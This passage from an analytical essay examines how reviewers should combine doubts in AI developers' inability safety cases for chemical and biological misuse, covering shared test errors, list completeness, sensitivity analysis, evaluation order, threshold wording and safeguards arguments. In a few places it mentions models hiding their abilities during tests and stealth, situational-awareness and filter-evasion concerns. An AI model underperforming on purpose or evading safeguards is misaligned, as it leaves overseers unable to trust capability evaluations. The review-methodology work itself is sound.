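which comes to 7.7% when c is 0.5%. To stay within 5%, at least 0.88 points of the doubt in each claim must really come from the same errors.

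The reviewer might instead think a shared error is more likely than 1% but leave the other doubts unchanged. The next table varies c in this way. Its last column is for an actor who lacks steps 5 and 7.

| Shared error, c | Overall doubt, at most | Common-cause model | Claims 5 and 7 both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
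| 2% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The case fails if c exceeds 1.86%. A developer who relied on retests of earlier models would need 160 past cases with no shared errors to show with 95% confidence that c is below that limit. Developers are unlikely to have that many, so the 1% figure has to rest on direct checks of the prompts, the grader and the participants, and partly on judgement.

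### An actor who lacks steps 5 and 7

After the further tests, the chance that both claims are false, and that this actor therefore gets enough help, is 1% + 0.99 × 0.5% × 0.5%, or about 1.0%. Someone who assumed independence would multiply the full doubts in the two claims, 1.5% each, and get 0.022%, which is about 45 times too low.

The further tests halved the doubt in claim 7 from 3.0% to 1.5%, which matters for people who lack only step 7. But they made almost no difference for people who lack both steps 5 and 7, since the chance that both claims are false fell only from 1.02% to 1.00%. Nearly all of the remaining 1.00% comes from the shared error. If the developer worries about people who lack both steps, it should spend its money on a second grader or new participants rather than on more trials of either step.

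The 4.2% already includes cases where both claims are false, so this actor doesn't change the verdict if the limit is on the chance that at least one claim is false. Many such actors could change it if the limit is on expected harm.

### A step that nobody listed

So far the case assumes that the list of steps and actors is complete, and its overall doubt is 0.83 percentage points below the limit. If the reviewer is 98% confident that the list is complete, the overall doubt can be as high as 6.2%, and the case fails. It also fails at 99% confidence, where the overall doubt can be as high as 5.2%.

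Some methods would hide this. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Zhao and colleagues in which a system is safe if engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway found that when confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 85%, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 89.460%. With 0.01% confidence in completeness, it was still 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in completeness instead, so the same fall from 99.9% to 85% lowers confidence in safety from 89.9% to 76.5%. When the reviewer is 98% confident that the list is complete, their method gives the eight-step case a doubt of 6.1%, close to the 6.2% from the sum rule.

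A complete argument also has to cover ways around a step. DeepMind's argument assumed that a model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review* offers two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. If some actors can complete the eight-step process without step 7, the tests of step 7 provide no evidence about the risk from those actors, however many trials the developer ran.

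Small leftover concerns also use up the margin. Bloomfield and Rushby let an assessor set aside minor concerns only after checking that there aren't too many of them in total. If the list were certainly complete, the 0.83 points would have room for at most sixteen concerns with a doubt of 0.05% each.

If the reviewer does doubt the list by 2%, they should conclude that the developer has not shown the overall doubt to be below 5%, though the model may still be harmless. METR reached a similar verdict in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

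### Checks for the reviewer

Reviewers should write down their own estimates before they read the developer's. *Lessons from External Review* recommends this for the routes to harm and for the weakest parts of the argument, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's view tends to stay near it. The six reviewers needed about four person-months for one round. They also tried to weigh the evidence numerically and found the exercise valuable, but its outputs were not directly useful because the likelihoods were subjective and the tests overlapped. For the same reasons, the numbers in the eight-step case should be used to find out what the verdict depends on, not as precise estimates.

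The developer could correctly report the doubt about claim 7 as 0.5%, which excludes the shared error, or as 1.5%, which includes it. A reviewer who mistakes the remaining doubts for full doubts will add them up to 3.2% and leave out the shared error. A reviewer who mistakes full doubts for remaining doubts will count the shared error nine times and get 12.1%. A developer could also average the full doubts and report 98.6% confidence, but that is the average confidence in a single claim, not the confidence that all eight are true.

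A reviewer should also check whether the limit in any claim changed between drafts. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can choose between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. Suppose all the remaining doubt in claims 7 and 8 was sampling error, from 390 clean trials on each step. The developer could cut the doubt in each claim from 2% to 0.5% by running 138 more clean trials on each step, or by raising the limit from 1% to 1.35% without running any more trials. Both changes would reduce the overall doubt by the same amount, but raising the limit would permit more uplift.

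A reviewer can often tell from the total what the developer assumed about dependence. If the developer reports 10.6%, it combined the full doubts as though the eight tests had nothing in common. If it reports 4.1%, it treated only the remaining errors as independent, which is hardly worth disputing because dropping that assumption adds less than a tenth of a point. The reviewer's time should go to the assumption that the 1% is shared, which changes the total by seven points. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. For the eight-step case, such a checklist would cover who wrote the prompts, who graded the answers and which participants attempted which steps.

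**A large number of tests can hide an error they share.** DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, and *Lessons from External Review* found that nine followed one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose that claims 5 to 8 also rest on one test design, and that the chance that this design is misleading accounts for the whole 0.5% in each. Counting that chance once instead of four times lowers the limit on the overall doubt from 4.2% to 2.7%, but the chance that claims 5 and 7 are both false rises from 1.0% to 1.5%.

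A shared error can also come from an assumption in the argument. In an invented model of software testing by Bloomfield and Rushby, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging its output is unreliable. Their original argument had assumed this method was correct. When they required the specification to be clearly testable before testing began, the figure fell to 13%. They say they made up the probabilities, so only the direction of the change is informative. In the eight-step case, the grader accounts for 0.2 percentage points of c. If it accounted for 1.1 points, c would be 1.9% and the case would fail.

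**Which actors were left out.** Eight steps allow 247 different combinations of two or more missing steps, and the case has considered one. The reviewer doesn't have to calculate the rest separately, because the chance that all the claims are false is between 1% and 1.5% for each combination. The reviewer still doesn't know how many people lack each combination of steps or how often they try. Barrett and colleagues' checklist suggests looking for insiders, organised criminals and low-skill but persistent attackers. The low-skill attackers may lack many steps, and the shared error gives them almost the same chance of help as people who lack two.

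*Sensitivity analysis* varies the inputs of a calculation to see how much the result moves, and so whether any single input could change the verdict. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes a tornado graph, which varies each input in turn from no confidence to full confidence and shows the range of results as a bar. In its example, the most influential input could move confidence in the conclusion from 0.49 to 0.949. Full ranges are less helpful when every claim has to be true, because zero confidence in just one claim makes confidence in the whole zero. It is more useful to ask how far each input must rise before the overall doubt reaches 5%.

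| Input | Value in the case | Value at which the case reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about completeness | Not yet counted | 0.83% |
| Shared error, c | 1% | 1.86% |
| Any one of claims 5 to 8 | 0.5% | 1.34% |
| Claim 3 or claim 4 | 0.4% | 1.24% |
| Claim 1 or claim 2 | 0.2% | 1.04% |
| Claims 5 to 8 together | 0.5% each | 0.71% each |

Completeness is the input most likely to change the verdict, since few reviewers could say they are more than 99% sure that nobody has overlooked a step or an actor. Among the inputs that the developer did estimate, c can change by the smallest percentage before the verdict changes. The doubt in claim 1 could grow fivefold without changing the verdict.

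The last row follows the method of Hobbs and colleagues, changing all the items that share a label at the same time. Suppose one expert estimated the remaining doubt in claims 5 to 8. If she is habitually overconfident, all four figures should rise, and the case fails when they reach 0.71%. No expert can reliably tell a doubt of 0.5% from one of 0.71%. If the four claims instead shared a workshop that might have misled the testers, the reviewer would add the probability of that single error once, and the case would fail only if that probability reached 0.84%.

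Hobbs and colleagues found labelling by hand tedious and have not yet applied the method to a real safety case. They also admit that people can get around it. An approver who knows that the program flags quick approvals can leave a report unread for a couple of days before signing. The labels have to come from records that the developer keeps for other purposes, and the reviewer has to rerun the analysis whenever the case changes. METR (2026) similarly updated its review of Anthropic's report to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised to publish another version if the final text changed its opinion.

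## Deciding what to do when the target cannot be met

The eight-step case failed once the reviewer allowed a 2% doubt about the list of steps. A developer in that position can test more, claim less, or stop arguing inability and rely on safeguards. A developer has to finish every evaluation to show that a case passes, but can stop early if the doubt in any one claim exceeds the limit for the whole case, because the overall doubt is never below the largest single doubt. With a limit of 5%, for example, one claim with a doubt of 8% makes the case fail, however strong the other claims are.

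### Testing the claim most likely to fail first

Suppose evaluation i costs kᵢ and has a chance qᵢ of leaving so much doubt in its claim that the overall claim fails. Suppose also that these outcomes are independent and that the developer stops at the first failure. Evaluating claim 1 and then, if it passes, claim 2 costs on average

k₁ + (1 − q₁)k₂

The reverse order costs k₂ + (1 − q₂)k₁. Comparing the two, starting with claim 1 is cheaper if

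q₁/k₁ > q₂/k₂

The same comparison applies to any two adjacent claims in a longer list, so the developer should evaluate the claims in descending order of qᵢ/kᵢ. If all the evaluations cost the same, the claim most likely to fail comes first (own derivation).

For example, suppose each of ten evaluations takes a month. Nine have a 5% chance of ending the case and the tenth has a 50% chance. Starting with the tenth takes 4.7 months on average, while leaving it until last takes 8.0. Starting with it is worthwhile unless it takes more than ten times as long as each of the others (own calculation). Checks that the list is complete and that the claims share no error should be ordered in the same way. They will often come early, because an expert review of a list costs much less than a laboratory trial and is quite likely to find a gap.

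Under the AI Security Institute's advice to focus on the "easiest" risk models, by contrast, the developer skips the other tests after a pass.

When the limit is on expected harm, a doubtful claim is enough to defeat the case only if its own contribution to that harm, dᵢHᵢ, exceeds the tolerance. A 50% doubt about a step that hardly anyone needs help with may not be a reason to stop.

Stopping at the first failure also gives a developer a reason to repeat a failed evaluation until it passes. If a claim is false and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing it anyway, three attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 14% (own calculation). A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

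### Claiming less

What the developer should do next depends on why the claim failed. If the model clearly helped people with the step, better evidence will only confirm that it helps, so the developer has to narrow the claim or rely on safeguards. Better evidence could still support the claim if the model gave no help in the tests but the tests were weak.

The developer can narrow the claim, for example by limiting it to certain actors. In the clock example, with a 5% doubt in each claim, the chance that the model supplied enough help for somebody new was between 5% and 10%. If the developer makes a claim only about the teacher, who lacks steps 5 and 6, that chance is at most 5%, or 0.25% if the errors are independent (own calculation). But the machinists still have the model, which may be able to help them with step 2. The developer has to count the risk from them separately or find another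 argument that covers them.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much the wording of a threshold matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the developer's tests of the new model, describes two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to produce and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Under the wording that applied to Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could manage without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading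 specialists.

Anthropic calls this a clarification and thinks its past arguments hold under both wordings. However, the new wording requires more help from the model and less damage, since the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model could therefore cross one version and not the other. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that the model, without safeguards, can significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The old wording required significant help to such actors, but also far greater damage.

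A developer can also allow a larger uplift at each step. Tests that can't rule out a 1.2-fold increase in an actor's chance of success at each step may still rule out a 1.5-fold one. Over six steps, this change raises the permitted increase in the chance of finishing from threefold to elevenfold, for an actor whose starting chances are low enough to rise that much (own calculation). The extra uplift then counts against the risk tolerance.

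Counting competitors' models in the baseline has a similar effect, but Anthropic's baseline for Opus 4.8 is what a well-resourced team could achieve without frontier models, for example with the best models of 2023.

### Adding evidence of a different kind

When the tests are the weak point, the developer can support the doubtful claim with another kind of study, but should first work out whether a good result would reduce the doubt enough. To cut the doubt from 8% to 0.5%, a good result has to be about 17 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If half of the 8% comes from something that would also produce a good result in the new study, such as the model hiding its abilities, even a perfect result leaves about 4% (own calculation).

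The Opus 4.8 card includes an example of an error that another kind of evidence could catch. On one automated biology test, Opus 4.8 passed seven of ten items, while Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, passed none. Anthropic believes that the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. The company doesn't use this test to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A developer who did would have mistaken the grading error for inability. Running the same script again would have repeated the error, but an expert reading the answers could have found it.

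On another test, Opus 4.8 predicted the properties of biological sequences slightly better than Mythos Preview, with correlations of 0.786 and 0.768. In response, Anthropic added a measure limited to the top 5% of predictions, because a real project would pursue only the best candidates. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Anthropic's reason is sensible, but a reviewer should give less weight to a measure that a developer adds to explain an unwelcome result than to one chosen in advance.

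Evidence from people takes a lot of work to gather. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials on Opus 4.8, reasoning that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. But human evidence was decisive for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic (2026), the model made modest gains on automated tests for CB-2, but expert red-teamers found its new ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor, which kept it below the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also notes how much the finding depends on evaluations that need intensive human work.

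### Testing the whole process at once

Testing the whole process at once produces a single claim, so there are no separate doubts to add up. It also captures effects that separate tests miss, such as a little help at every step, or a mistake at one step that ruins a later one. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 clean runs of the whole process, whereas ten separate claims required 528 clean trials each.

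But the result applies only to the kind of people who took part. The novice described earlier has a 0.1 chance at each of six steps. If the model raises the chance at step 6 to 0.9, the novice's chance of finishing is still only 9 in a million, and a trial of 1,000 such novices has a 99.1% chance of ending without a success. If the model gives no help at all, that chance is 99.9%. Because the trial will almost certainly end without a success in either case, a reviewer who began with a 5% doubt about step 6 would still have a 4.96% doubt after seeing that result.

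The actor who lacks only step 6 finishes 53% of the time with the same help and 0.6% of the time without it. If five such people tried with the help and all failed, the doubt about step 6 would fall from 5% to about 0.1% (own calculation). Testing five participants who lack only step 6 would therefore reveal far more about this danger than testing a thousand novices. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the same limitation because its participants were novices.

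A developer can recruit people who lack only one step, but it needs a separate group for each step that someone might lack. Ten groups produce ten results, and the doubts about those results add up just as the doubts about ten steps did. A whole-process trial avoids this only if one type of actor accounts for most of the danger.

End-to-end scores can understate help in the same way when the model works alone. Anthropic gave its models two long virology tasks and scored two parts of each as well as the whole. On the first task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.87 on the parts and 0.77 end to end, which is below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On both tasks, the end-to-end scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview equal the product of their two part scores to two decimal places (own calculation), so they seem to have been calculated from the parts rather than measured in a separate test.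 The relevant score for someone who needed help with only the first part is 0.88.

### Arguing from safeguards

A developer who can't defend the claim that its model is unable to help with misuse can argue instead that safeguards will keep people from getting that help. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer attacks its own safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, then enters the estimate in a quantitative model of how much that effort dissuades people from misuse. It keeps the resulting risk figure up to date after release so that it can respond quickly to new threats.

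One filter can cover all ten steps, and perhaps some that nobody listed, and the developer can strengthen it after release. It works only while the developer controls access to the model, so it is little use once anyone can download the weights and remove the protections. A single way around the filter could also give the same person help with every step, which is the worst kind of shared error when an actor lacks several of them. Filters also hinder legitimate users. For example, Anthropic's broader biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 restrict research capabilities that people could use for good as well as harm.

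Evidence of inability still counts once the argument also relies on safeguards, because misuse then requires both that the model can help and that somebody gets past the safeguards. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the inability claim is wrong and a 5% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance of both is 2% if the two are independent, and at most 5% however they are related. If the chance that the inability claim is wrong were 90%, the chance of both would be 4.5%, again assuming independence (own calculation). The AI Security Institute expects most safeguards arguments to need some inability claims, for instance that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

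### What developers did when they could not rule out uplift

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model provided the uplift covered by ASL-3. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

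A year after Opus 4, Anthropic wrote of CB-1 in the Opus 4.8 card that it is "hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold". The results were consistent with significant uplift, so Anthropic relied on safeguards, including real-time classifiers and rewards for people who report ways around them. With these in place, it rated the remaining catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible. In September 2026, Anthropic found it similarly difficult to say whether any model passes CB-1, and rated the remaining risk for Mythos 5.1 as low but not negligible. Neither rating comes with a number, so readers can't tell how much the estimate changed.

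For CB-1, the doubt is obviously too large to support an inability argument, so the missing number matters little when choosing between arguing inability and relying on safeguards. Anthropic has therefore put its effort into better tests for CB-2 instead of improving the ones for CB-1. The drawback is that Anthropic knows less about what the model would reveal if the safeguards failed.

CB-2 is harder because Anthropic still claims that its models fall short of it. In September 2026, the company found that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons and had not improved on its weaknesses. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the literature by relying on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that went unnoticed when the user lacked expertise. These errors are reassuring only about teams with no one who would notice them. The teams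 that Anthropic has in mind for CB-2 have millions of dollars and recent PhDs but lack a leading specialist, so how often they would catch such errors matters to the finding.

Several of the CB-2 findings also depend on one another. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 could not cross CB-2 because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 card, summarises that model's biology finding in the same way. Anthropic also cleared Sonnet 5.5 by comparing it with Opus 5.5. By the sum rule, the doubt about the weaker model is at most the doubt about the stronger one plus the doubt about whether it is stronger in the ways that matter. If those are 5% and 3%, the limit is 8% (own calculation). An error in the Mythos Preview assessment would undermine the case for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, much as an error in a shared grader would undermine several step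 claims.

The chemical and biological section of the Opus 4.8 card gives no probability that a threshold claim is true and no rule for combining test results. Anthropic's summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also omit both. The Opus 4.8 card sets pass marks for individual tests and then gives an overall judgement, so an outsider can't check how the doubts in those tests affected that judgement.

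### Whether strict addition would fail every model

A developer might object that adding up doubts would make every inability claim fail. With ten steps and a total limit of 5%, each claim can carry only 0.5% doubt, and hardly any evaluation of human misuse can support that much confidence. A rule that every model fails can't help a board decide which ones to release, so the developer might argue that the board would do better to rely on experts' overall judgement.

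The objection is right that a combined figure means little if people write 95% beside every claim out of habit, and that a verdict of "fail" is of little use on its own.

But not every model fails the rule. A model that can't write a coherent set of instructions is useless at all ten steps for the same obvious reason. The reviewer can count the doubt about that reason once, and that doubt might be well below 1%. The AI Security Institute considers its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. If frontier models fail and much weaker ones pass, the rule distinguishes between them. For CB-1, Anthropic reached the same verdict on its own frontier models without adding up doubts.

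A total that misses the target can still guide decisions. Its breakdown shows which claims contribute the most doubt, and the total can be combined with the chance that safeguards fail, which gives different results for a 40% doubt and a 90% doubt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses its own biological risk model in a similar way, to identify missing evidence, because it considers the existing evidence too limited for a numerical threshold. A developer can do the same with a sum of doubts by publishing the total, the largest contributions and the result that would change the decision.

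Findings about inability affect the restrictions placed on a model as well as the decision to release it. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that none of them crosses CB-2. It still restricts biology research more broadly in Opus 5.5 than in the other two, which it considers well below Opus 5.5 in work on novel weapons. That choice depends on how capable each model is and how sure the company can be, even though none of the three qualifies as unable to help.
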